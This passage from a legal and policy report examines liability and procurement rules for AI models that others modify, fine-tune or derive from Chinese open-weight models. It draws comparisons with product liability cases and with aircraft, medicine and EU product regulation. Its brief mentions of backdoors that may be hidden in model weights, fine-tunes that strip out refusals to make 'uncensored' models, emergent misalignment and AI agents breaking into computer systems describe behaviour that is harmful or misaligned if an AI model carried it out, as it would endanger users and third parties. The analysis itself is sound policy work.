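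According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also include a standard for where models come from and an AI "bill of materials" that would list a system's components. A ban on "Chinese-developed" models needs a rule for those that Americans have changed. The rules already in force or under discussion handle this quite differently.

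Congress has already barred contractors from using "covered artificial intelligence" on Defense Department contracts, according to the text of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* in AGORA. The term covers any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", that DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer or certain related companies developed. The Secretary of Defense can extend the ban to AI from other companies, including any based in China, and can grant waivers, for example for research and testing.

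The law doesn't define a model derived from a covered one. An American contractor that fine-tunes a DeepSeek model could argue that it developed the new model itself, and that "successor" refers only to DeepSeek's own later models. The government could reply that the contractor is still using DeepSeek's weights, nearly all of which are almost unchanged. The government's reading seems better for a light fine-tune, since otherwise an afternoon of training would be enough to get around the ban. It is less convincing for a model like Composer 2.5, and the law sets no threshold between the two cases.

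The No Adversarial AI Act, a 2025 bill, has a similar gap. It would have a federal council list AI models developed in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to ThePrint. A list works well for a named model, but Qwen alone has so many derivatives that the council would need either a general rule for them or a very long list.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a stricter rule in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Contractors could use only AI systems "developed and produced in the United States", with no components that non-US entities had manufactured, developed or controlled. A foreign model fine-tuned in the United States would not qualify, because its base weights would remain a foreign component. In *Gibson-Thomsen*, by contrast, the origin of the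 Japanese wood stopped mattering once the wood was part of a brush.

Lawyers and contractors objected that the draft was vague. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* points out that the draft did not explain when a system counted as "developed and produced" in the United States. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) wanted to exempt AI that supported a contractor's work but did not directly produce what the government was buying.

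GSA dropped the outright ban in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised clause requires contractors to "maximize" their use of language models developed, managed and operated by US companies free of foreign control. Incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, are acceptable if they bring no security or foreign-control risk. Calling a fine-tuned model's base weights incidental would be odd, so a lightly modified Qwen would probably still count against a contractor, even on American servers.

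The revision also separates a model's developer, which "designs, trains, or makes available the foundational model", from an integrator, which adapts it for a particular use. The hospital supplier looks like an integrator. Cursor could be either, since it adapted Kimi for a particular use but did most of the training. Each role has its own contract terms, which the main contractor must pass on to the companies in that role. This assumes that those companies will sign a contract. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Someone who downloads Qwen from a public website doesn't negotiate a contract with Alibaba, and so has no opportunity to raise these terms.

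The older customs test, substantial transformation, still applies to many federal purchases. Commercial information technology is exempt from the Buy American Act, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), but purchases under the Trade Agreements Act still depend on the test, and China is not an approved country. Composer might therefore count as a new American product under the Trade Agreements Act, because of its name, its specialised use and the amount of American training behind it, but be prohibited under a rule against Chinese components.

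The better answer depends on the rule's purpose. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* reports that Senator Tom Cotton wants the ban partly because Chinese developers may have hidden backdoors in their weights. A backdoor is a concealed behaviour that a particular input triggers. If one survived Cursor's training, it would be just as dangerous in a product with a new name and use. A component rule therefore suits this purpose better than substantial transformation, although testing the finished model would be more direct where a reliable test exists.

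The House chairs do not follow lineage consistently, either. They accuse Chinese developers of harvesting the outputs of American models to copy their capabilities, yet treat the resulting models as Chinese. They also worry that a Chinese model remains Chinese in important ways after Americans have modified it. This position could be defended by distinguishing copied weights from copied outputs, but a law would have to state the distinction. It would also need a way to prove a model's lineage when the modifier has not disclosed it.

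*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that officials have discussed a milder measure, requiring companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, to disclose that use on their websites. This is close to the original purpose of origin marking, which was to let buyers refuse foreign goods. But ordinary marking covers the finished article, not its materials. Congress has passed separate laws when it wanted companies to disclose components, as it did for cars and for certain minerals from conflict zones.

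### Origin and responsibility

Customs law is more useful for deciding whether a model is new than for deciding who is responsible for it. When the court ruled that Gibson-Thomsen's brushes did not need a Japanese mark, it did not decide who would pay if the wood splintered. Drilling holes in the wood also did not give the company a duty to inspect it. An origin decision determines how a good is labelled, which can affect its price and who may buy it, but it doesn't require anyone to make the good safe.

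Customs law also has to assign a product a single country of origin, even if it is a printer with parts from four countries, whereas safety duties can be divided between the developer of base model A and the hospital supplier. If Customs ruled that the supplier's assistant was a new American product, a patient harmed by a bad note would still have to rely on product liability law.

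## When does changing a product shift liability to whoever changed it?

In an ordinary American negligence case, the injured patient would have to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care, and most of the evidence would be in that company's records. Strict product liability is easier for the patient to prove, because a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, however careful it was. But the patient still has to show that the product was defective when the company sold it, which is difficult if somebody else has changed it since.

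State judges made most of this law. Many states built on section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 402A, a commercial seller is strictly liable for a defective product that reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold".

The Institute was less sure about products that a buyer was expected to change. Its official comments took no position on them but gave examples. If raw coffee beans contained arsenic, the seller could hardly escape liability just because another company had roasted them. A maker of pig iron, which has many uses, was less likely to be liable if the iron turned out to be unsuitable for a child's tricycle. Liability depended on whether responsibility for finding and preventing the danger had shifted to the company that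 changed the product. Base model A resembles pig iron because it has many uses. But if A had learned from its training data that a dangerous combination of drugs was safe, that error would be more like the arsenic.

### The safety gate and the meat grinder

New York gives manufacturers one of the strongest defences when someone else modifies their product. The defence comes from the Court of Appeals' decision in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980). Reed-Prentice had fitted a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate and switches that stopped the machine from running while the gate was open. The buyer, Plastic Jewel, wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window to let the cord through. In 1971 Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked there for about three weeks, got his hand through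 the hole while the machine was running. A jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice and the rest on Plastic Jewel.

The court threw out the verdict, although Reed-Prentice had known about the holes. Its representatives had seen them in other machines at the factory, and the company had complained about them in a letter while refusing to redesign the gate. The majority held that the machine was safe when Reed-Prentice sold it. A maker was not responsible when a buyer destroyed a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Makers had to plan for foreseeable uses of an unaltered product, such as prying open a can with a screwdriver, but did not have to design safety features that nobody could get around. New York courts were still applying the rule in 2022.

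The "uncensored" models on Hugging Face fit this rule closely. Stripping out A's refusals is like cutting a hole in the gate, and under *Robinson* A's developer would not be liable for the consequences, even though it knew that people do this. The hospital supplier's case is less obvious because the supplier did not set out to disable anything. A's developer would still have a defence if the fine-tuning had made a safe model dangerous. But the defence fails if A itself leaves out the same drug interaction when given the same patient's record, because then the fine-tuning did not cause the injury.

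The rule can leave a victim with nobody to sue. The court acknowledged that workers' compensation law often prevents an injured employee from suing the employer who made the machine dangerous, but it would not make the manufacturer pay instead. Someone harmed by an uncensored model could be in a similar position if an anonymous account modified it.

Later decisions narrowed the defence in ways that may matter a lot for AI. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1985), a roll of paper fell on a forklift driver's head after someone had removed the overhead guard. The New York Appellate Division distinguished *Robinson* because the maker might have made the guard removable so that the forklift could do more kinds of work. New York courts also refused to apply the defence automatically when a customer had added stairs and a service platform to a baler, because the baler's maker had encouraged the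 use of a platform. Developers publish open weights partly so that other people can change them, and some supply instructions for fine-tuning. A New York judge could reasonably decide that the developer of such a model intended it to be fine-tuned.

Another exception concerns safety features that do not last. In the New York Court of Appeals case *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, the rotating driveline of a tractor-driven post-hole digger caught and severely injured Jessica Bowers. The owner had removed the digger's plastic safety shield after years of use damaged it beyond repair. The New York Appellate Digest's *A Third-Party’s Removal of a Safety Device Did Not Require Summary Judgment* explains that the defence did not protect the manufacturer as a matter of law, because there was evidence that the shield was defective and that the owner had removed it for this reason.

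Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. A victim's lawyer could argue that safeguards which do not survive ordinary fine-tuning were defective from the start, and cite the data filtering by O'Brien and colleagues as a better design. But that filtering covered only biological threats, so citing it would help someone harmed by a biological weapon much more than a patient harmed by a careless medical note.

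The New York Court of Appeals further limited the effect of *Robinson* in 1998, in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*. Pfotenhauer recounts that Luis Liriano lost a hand and forearm in a meat grinder whose guard his employer had removed. Hobart, the maker, had put no warning on the grinder against using it without the guard. The jury assigned a third of the total responsibility to Liriano and divided the liability between the two companies, with 95% on the employer and 5% on Hobart.

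Under *Robinson*, Liriano could not sue over the grinder's design. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals decided that he could still sue over the missing warning, because a warning costs much less than a tamper-proof design and makers are well placed to learn how people alter their products. A maker does not have to warn about obvious dangers or dangers the user already knows. In another New York appeal, published on FindLaw, a maker had learned that a buyer planned to disable a machine's safety devices. The judges let the case continue because the two sides disputed whether the maker had given an adequate warning.

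Under *Liriano*, the hospital's patient has a better argument that A's developer failed to warn than that it designed the model badly. Even if the developer did not have to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, it might have to warn about dangers it knew of, such as emergent misalignment. Developers usually put such warnings in the model card, which the supplier can read but the doctor and patient probably never see.

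### States that ask whether the maker could have foreseen the change

Judge Fuchsberg, who dissented in *Robinson*, thought Reed-Prentice should be liable because it knew that Plastic Jewel would cut the hole. According to an expert witness, the $28,000 machine could have been made safe either with controls that kept both of the operator's hands busy, for $200, or with a different kind of gate, for $400 to $500. Fuchsberg compared the sale to giving a loaded gun to a child, and cited decisions from New Jersey, California and Michigan in support. In the Michigan case, *Fredericks v. General Motors*, the court held that a company could be liable for supplying equipment to a small tool shop if it had reason to know that the shop would use the equipment unsafely.

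Some states let a jury consider foreseeability even when the product has changed. In Soler v. Castmaster (1984), New Jersey's highest court held that a maker could remain strictly liable for an altered machine if it could have foreseen the alteration and the original design helped cause the injury. Hacker and Holweg cite Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan (1995), in which an Ohio court said that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect.

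In these states, the developer of an open-weight model could hardly argue that it had not foreseen uncensored versions. A plaintiff could use OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, for example, as evidence that the company knew what others might do with the model. That risk could discourage developers from testing, although a developer that tests nothing would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

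Even when a developer could foresee a change, the plaintiff usually has to show that the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. Reed-Prentice could have made its machine safe for less than 2% of the machine's price. A's developer has no comparable fix for a fine-tune on someone else's faulty medical notes. It can foresee that people will train A on medical records, but it doesn't know who they are or what mistakes the records contain. The foreseeability test would therefore matter a lot for uncensored models and probably less for the hospital supplier.

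### A base model as a component

Product liability lawyers also distinguish between a finished product and its parts. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute published in 1998, the supplier of a part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm. If the part was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design and this integration made the product defective. Without this limit, a company that makes screws would have to study every machine that contains them.

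The hospital supplier's assistant contains A's weights, so A is at least roughly a component. If a defect in A caused the assistant to miss the drug interaction, A's developer would be liable. If the supplier's training data caused the error, the developer would be liable only if it had substantially helped integrate A into the assistant. Publishing weights and a general guide to fine-tuning would probably not be enough. The developer might be liable if its engineers had helped the supplier choose its data and test the assistant, or if it had trained the assistant on its own servers to meet the supplier's needs.

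The comparison works best for an unmodified model connected to other software, because the model stays the same, as a screw does inside a machine. Fine-tuning changes the part itself, so a judge might prefer to treat it as a modification. The two doctrines can also apply together. In *Frey v. Rockford Safety Equipment Co.*, the New York Appellate Division used *Robinson* to protect the makers of two safety components in a punch press, because the injured worker's employer had defeated the components' purpose.

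The supplier of a harmless part may still have to warn about the finished product. In Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries (2019), companies had supplied the US Navy with equipment such as pumps and turbines, often without the asbestos insulation or parts that it needed to work. Two sailors exposed to asbestos developed cancer, and their families sued the equipment makers. The Supreme Court held that a maker must warn if three conditions are met:

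- its product requires the added part
- the maker knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use
- the maker has no reason to believe that users will realise this

The Court rejected a broader rule requiring makers to warn whenever they could foresee their product being combined with a dangerous part. It also rejected the makers' argument that they never had to warn about parts they had not supplied. The decision applies to maritime cases, but state courts have faced the same problem. The New York Court of Appeals also recognised a duty to warn about certain known and foreseeable combinations with another company's product in *In the Matter of Eighth Judicial District Asbestos Litigation* (2016).

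Under the *DeVries* test, A's developer would probably not have to warn about the supplier's medical data, because A works without it. A developer that releases a raw pretrained model, which can complete text but has not been trained to follow instructions, might be closer to the pump makers, because such a model needs further training for most commercial uses. Even then, the developer would have to warn only if it knew that the combination was likely to be dangerous.

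### Google and Character.AI

An American judge has applied the component rule to a language model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. The company's two founders had previously developed LaMDA, a conversational language model, at Google, which had refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia also sued Google, partly as the maker of a component.

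In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss that claim. Judges must assume at this stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling meant only that Google could be liable if Garcia proved them. The claim would not have survived if she had alleged only that Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. The judge cited a case in which drug companies had not supplied a component merely because a generic manufacturer copied their label. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app's underlying model was first built at Google.

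The judge also accepted that Google might have taken a substantial part in the integration. Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud services, including the specialised chips that ran the model. This part of the ruling is less convincing. In an earlier case about car seats, a supplier had not participated enough merely by designing the seats with the carmaker, and renting out computers seems less like integration than joint design does. If renting out computers were enough, large cloud companies could be liable for many of their customers' models. When discussing a separate claim that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing, the judge gave a better reason, which was that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' specific needs.

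On this reasoning, a company that publishes a paper about A's design does not supply a component, but one that publishes A's weights probably does. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore be easier to sue as a component maker than Google was, because the weights would indisputably be in the product. The patient would still have to show that A was defective or that its developer took a substantial part in integrating it into the product.

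The patient might also struggle to show that the assistant's mistake came from a defective product. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) quotes the judge's reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. Garcia had complained, for instance, about how closely the chatbots imitated people. A wrong sentence in a medical note looks more like content, so the patient's lawyer would need to trace it to a design decision, such as training on unchecked records or releasing the assistant without testing it for drug interactions.

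Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). No jury decided whether that was true. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Other judges can adopt the reasoning of the earlier ruling that let the suit proceed, but it does not bind them, and no appeals court reviewed it.

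Companies still dispute whether a chatbot is a product. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argues, among other things, that ChatGPT cannot be a product. Because OpenAI developed both the model and the chatbot, a ruling might settle that question without deciding how to divide liability between a developer and a modifier.

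### The AI LEAD Act and other bills

The US Congress could replace this case law with a federal rule. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue the developers of AI systems for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates the system, would be liable as a developer if they made a "substantial modification" to the system or intentionally misused it.

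The bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change by a deployer that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate, and that alters the system's purpose, use, function or design. A change that only reduces risk does not count. The original developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. This exemption does not cover claims based on negligence or missing warnings, so the result would be fairly close to *Liriano*.

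The definition works badly for open weights. If A's licence allows fine-tuning, the developer has authorised the hospital supplier's change, so it cannot be a substantial modification however much it alters A. A use that the developer intended is not a substantial modification either. If the developer has specified no intended use, a court would have to infer one from the developer's target market and how it distributed the system, which for a general-purpose model could include almost any use.

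But the supplier might be a developer from the start. The bill defines a developer to include anyone who designs or produces an AI system, and it defines design to include fine-tuning. This is the better reading, because the supplier chose the training data and sells the result under its own name. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating how the bill applies to someone who fine-tunes a model and sells it. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that existing liability rules generally wrongly treat fine-tuning as ordinary use, even though it can change a model's behaviour and risks. Zhang would base liability on who controls the model's capabilities, and would require modifiers to disclose risks and keep records.

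Another clause in the bill would affect products built on Chinese models. If the original developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise impossible to hold to account, a deployer could owe everything the developer would have owed. An American hospital using an assistant based on Qwen could therefore have to pay for a defect in Alibaba's weights, even if the hospital had changed nothing. The bill would let the hospital try to recover the money from Alibaba, but that right is of little use if American courts cannot reach the company. If the developer can pay and is already in the case, the judge would have to release a deployer who had neither modified nor misused the system.

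The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and in August PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as introduced. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy later introduced a bill in October to make both developers and operators liable when AI agents break into computer systems. Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A company that fine-tunes an agent and then operates it might be liable on both grounds. At a Senate hearing on the subject, the law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to go further and make AI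 developers strictly liable.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European lawmakers have settled some questions that are still open in the United States. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly includes software among products, and its introductory notes name AI systems as an example. Software counts whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The maker is liable for a defect even if it was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

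A company that substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. To decide what is substantial, a court starts with the product safety rules that apply. If those set no threshold, a change is substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. Hacker and Holweg want courts to use the AI Act's definition, so that anyone who becomes a provider under that Act also becomes a manufacturer under product liability law.

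Neither test depends on the amount of training compute. A tiny fine-tune that removed A's refusals could be a substantial modification, and a very large one might not be if it left the purpose and risks unchanged. The more changes a developer foresees in its risk assessment, the fewer count as substantial. A developer that wanted to pass liability on could therefore have a reason to foresee fewer changes, although a poor risk assessment would hardly help it in court if its own model proved defective.

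The meaning of "control" may cause more trouble. A manufacturer controls a modification if it makes the change itself or "authorises or consents to" someone else making it. A developer that fine-tunes a model on its own servers for a customer clearly controls the change. With open weights, control depends on whether a licence that lets anyone modify the model counts as consent. If it does, A's developer could remain liable for modifications it has never seen, and could not defend itself by showing that the defect appeared only after release.

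The directive's introductory notes suggest otherwise, at least for connecting products. Under them, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. An open licence goes further than not prohibiting changes, but it falls well short of approving a particular one. It would make little sense to hold A's developer responsible for every fine-tune because it used a standard licence, so a court should probably require more specific approval.

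The hospital supplier is likely to be liable under any of these readings. It develops the assistant and sells it under its own name, which makes it a manufacturer of the assistant. A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component it built in, so the patient could claim from the supplier even if the mistake came entirely from A. The patient could also claim from A's developer, as the maker of the defective component. If both are liable, either may have to pay the full amount and can then try to recover a share from the other. Under *Robinson*, by contrast, a modification can free the original maker of all liability.

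A modifier has a defence if the defect is "related to a part of the product not affected by the modification". This is easier to apply to a car with a new engine and old brakes than to a fine-tuned model. A full fine-tune changes every weight, and even a low-rank adapter changes the results of calculations that use the original weights. Running the same records through A and the assistant, as Hacker and Holweg suggest, would be more informative than looking for an untouched part. The supplier may not have this defence anyway, because the directive gives it to people who modify an existing product, and a patient's lawyer would argue that the supplier had made a new product with A as a component.

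A's developer has a different defence as a component maker, which is that it does not have to pay if the defect came from the supplier's product design or instructions. It cannot rely on a warning to make a defective model safe, and neither company can use a contract or licence to limit what it owes the patient. The supplier also does not owe less because a doctor signed the note without checking it. However, a small software company can agree with a business customer that the customer will not seek repayment from it after compensating a victim.

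Technical complexity is also less of an obstacle for the patient than in many American cases. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely, but proving it would be excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, the court must presume it. The company can then try to disprove it. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to certain property and data. It does not cover discrimination on its own, so a fine-tune that made a model more biased would usually fall under other laws.

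### Open-source models and the start date

The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads an uncensored model for free would normally be exempt, as would most non-profit research groups. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the defects instead of the software's original developers. In the hospital example, the supplier would therefore have to pay for mistakes in A that it could neither see nor prevent.

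It is doubtful that the large open-weight developers qualify for the exemption. The directive describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, but developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data and often the training code. The exemption also applies only to non-commercial activity, and a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. Alibaba gives away Qwen's weights but sells cloud services for running AI models, so a court could see the free release as part of its business. A court could also take the opposite view, because the directive's notes give only payment and some uses of personal data as examples of commercial supply.

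An account that compresses and republishes other developers' models could count as a distributor if it operates commercially, even if its changes are too small to make it a manufacturer. A distributor can become liable if the victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, asks the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and gets no answer within a month. These accounts therefore have good reason to record where each model came from.

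The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. Member states must write the directive into their own law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country is late, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, though national judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

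Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. For some years, different rules could therefore apply to the two companies in the hospital case. If A went online before 9 December 2026 and the assistant goes on sale afterwards, the supplier is clearly under the new rules, while A's developer could argue that the old ones still apply to its model.

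## How do regulators of aircraft, vehicles and medicines treat changes made by others?

The hospital's patient can use product liability law only after something has gone wrong. For aircraft, vehicles, medicines and many other products, regulators also decide in advance who must check a change and what they must prove. Williams and colleagues suggest in an appendix that AI regulators could borrow from several of these systems. Some features would transfer better than others, mainly because engineers can usually tell which parts of an aircraft a change affects, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a model.

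### Aircraft

An aircraft design needs a type certificate, a regulator's approval that it meets the safety rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, and the cost and hours of the work don't affect the classification.

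According to the FAA, a company that holds a type certificate must first classify its own change as minor or major. The FAA can let a company approve a minor change before submitting any data. For a major change, the applicant must submit data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the safety rules, and certify that it has complied.

The certificate holder can add a major change to its own certificate. Anyone else who wants to make one, such as a company that fits new wingtips to another manufacturer's airliner, needs a supplemental type certificate. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplemental Type Certificates*, this consists of the original type certificate and the approval of the change. The FAA therefore approves the wingtips only for that design, and the company would need another approval to fit them to a different design. By the same logic, a low-rank adapter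 that was safe on base model A would need new tests before anyone used it with A's successor.

The rules on supplemental certificates do not require the original manufacturer to give its design data to the modifier, but the manufacturer still has some duties to everyone who flies the aircraft. If the FAA finds that the original design is unsafe and needs changing, the manufacturer must submit a fix on request and make the details available to operators.

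Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a modifier needs a new type certificate rather than a supplemental one if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA has to carry out a "substantially complete investigation". This rule depends on how much of the earlier safety work is still valid, whereas the European Commission's one-third threshold depends on how much compute the modifier used. The two rules would probably give the same result for Cursor's Composer 2.5, because safety tests of Kimi K2.5 are weak evidence about a model that has had several times as much training since. They would give different results for a small fine-tune that removes A's refusals, because it would be a major change but use almost no compute.

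A modifier could try to avoid scrutiny by splitting one large change into many small ones. The FAA guards against this by considering all relevant earlier changes when it decides whether a new one is "significant". A significant change generally has to meet today's safety rules, while a lesser one may be able to meet older rules. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. An AI regulator could adopt that test fairly directly. If the developer of model A judged it safe on the assumption that it refuses dangerous requests, a fine-tune that removes the refusals would be significant whatever its size. Reviewing earlier changes would be harder for a model many generations removed from its base model, since modifiers often don't record the earlier models in the lineage.

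Classifying changes by their effect also causes more disputes than a numerical threshold would. AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010) reports that an association of parts makers complained that draft FAA guidance on distinguishing minor from major changes seemed to add uncertainty.

Williams and colleagues see the supplemental certificate as a way to make sure that "the whole system remains safe", and suggest evaluating modified models in a similar way. The actual check is narrower. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, the applicant has to evaluate the change and its effect on the product, but does not have to certify the whole product again. This is possible because an engineer can show, for example, that new wingtips affect the wing and the handling but not the cabin's oxygen supply.

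Fine-tuning has no such boundary, because emergent misalignment means that a fine-tune may affect the entire model. A regulator who copied the aircraft rules would have to require a full set of tests for even a tiny fine-tune or accept that some effects will go unnoticed. The regulator would also need an approved original to start from, but A's developer released the model without anything like a type certificate.

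### Medicines

Medicine regulators in the EU and the UK grade changes to a licensed drug ("variations") by risk. Williams and colleagues explain that a company only has to notify the regulator of a minor change, such as a slight adjustment to manufacturing, but needs approval before making a major change that could affect safety, quality or efficacy. In the EU, a change gets the lightest treatment only if it meets every condition listed for it. Otherwise, it usually moves to a higher risk class. Health Canada (2026) also sorts manufacturing changes into reporting categories, with conditions and supporting data for each.

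An AI regulator could write a similar list. For example, quantization to 4 bits by a well-known method might need only a notification if the compressed model matched the original on a set of safety tests. Somebody would have to update the list as methods changed.

However, the company that varies a medicine normally holds the licence for it and has full knowledge of its own manufacturing process and earlier test results. Variations are therefore a better comparison for a developer updating its own model than for a modifier such as the hospital supplier.

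According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to sell a generic version of another company's medicine must give the US regulator evidence that it has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength as the original. The generic company does not have to repeat the original clinical trials, because the regulator relies on their results. The original company does not have to hand over its manufacturing process.

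Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could similarly show that its model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original. This would work very well for quantization, because an account that republishes compressed models could run both versions on the same questions and publish the differences. It would work less well for the hospital supplier, whose assistant is supposed to behave differently from A.

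Equal scores are also weaker evidence of equivalence for models than for pills. Two pills with the same active ingredient at the same strength have a common reason to work alike, which two models with the same score may lack. A standard test can also miss a harmful change to a model, as Domingues and colleagues found. In commercial terms, a distilled model is probably AI's closest equivalent to a generic drug because it imitates another company's product, but it shares no ingredient with the original that a regulator could check.

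### EU product rules

Most machines, toys and electrical goods go on sale in the EU without prior government approval. The manufacturer assesses the product, sometimes with an outside body, signs a declaration that it complies with EU rules and attaches the CE mark. Someone who later changes the product may have to do all this again.

The European Commission's *'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) describes when. The guide is not binding, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes, but authorities and companies use it widely, and the Commission has drawn on it for its guidelines on AI models. Cooley's *The new blue* (2022) sets out its three-part test. A changed product counts as new if:

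- its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased
- someone then supplies it on the market, or puts it into service where the rules cover that

The new Product Liability Directive uses nearly the same wording, so a modifier who has to reassess a product will often also be liable for it as a manufacturer. Software updates can also meet the test. CMS's *2022 Blue Guide* gives the example of an update that changes a product's intended functions or performance when the initial risk assessment did not anticipate the change.

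The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has a narrower definition. A "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either additional guards or protective devices that involve altering the machine's safety controls, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Most of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Baker McKenzie.

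Whoever makes such a change becomes the manufacturer and must declare "on its sole responsibility" that the machine complies. If the change affects the safety of only one machine in a production line, the duty covers only that machine. An amateur who modifies a machine for their own use is exempt. Importers and distributors become manufacturers more easily, either by selling the product under their own name or by changing it so that its compliance "might be affected".

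These distinctions would be useful for AI. Someone who fine-tunes A at home and keeps the result would have no duties, but would lose the exemption by uploading it for others. An account that compresses popular models would face the stricter rule for distributors, which seems right because millions of people rely on it. The test of whether a change makes new protection necessary also works without measuring compute, and an uncensored model would clearly meet it.

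The condition that the manufacturer did not foresee the change is harder to apply. A machine's manufacturer keeps its technical documentation for the authorities, while buyers get the instructions and the declaration. A modifier may therefore be unable to tell which changes the manufacturer foresaw in its risk assessment. A's developer would need to publish at least the part of its assessment that covers foreseen changes before the hospital supplier could tell whether its change was substantial.

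The EU also uses the term inconsistently. The AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and two other laws define it differently, according to *The Download* (2024) by DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association. The European Parliament has called for a single definition. Ashton (2026) reports in *European product act* that the Commission planned to propose revising the general framework in the third quarter of 2026. A 2022 evaluation had found that the framework focuses on when a product first goes on the market, although compliance might need checking again after repair or recycling.

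The Machinery Regulation requires the first manufacturer of incomplete machinery to supply assembly instructions and a declaration of which requirements the product already meets. American rules for trucks require more.

### Trucks built in stages

A truck manufacturer often sells a chassis with a cab, and another company turns it into an ambulance or a delivery van. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had to rewrite its early rules for these vehicles after losing in court. The judges in Rex Chainbelt v. Volpe (1973) required a "dual certification" for a chassis with a cab, in which the first manufacturer had to certify its part and the final manufacturer had to certify the rest (NHTSA, 2005).

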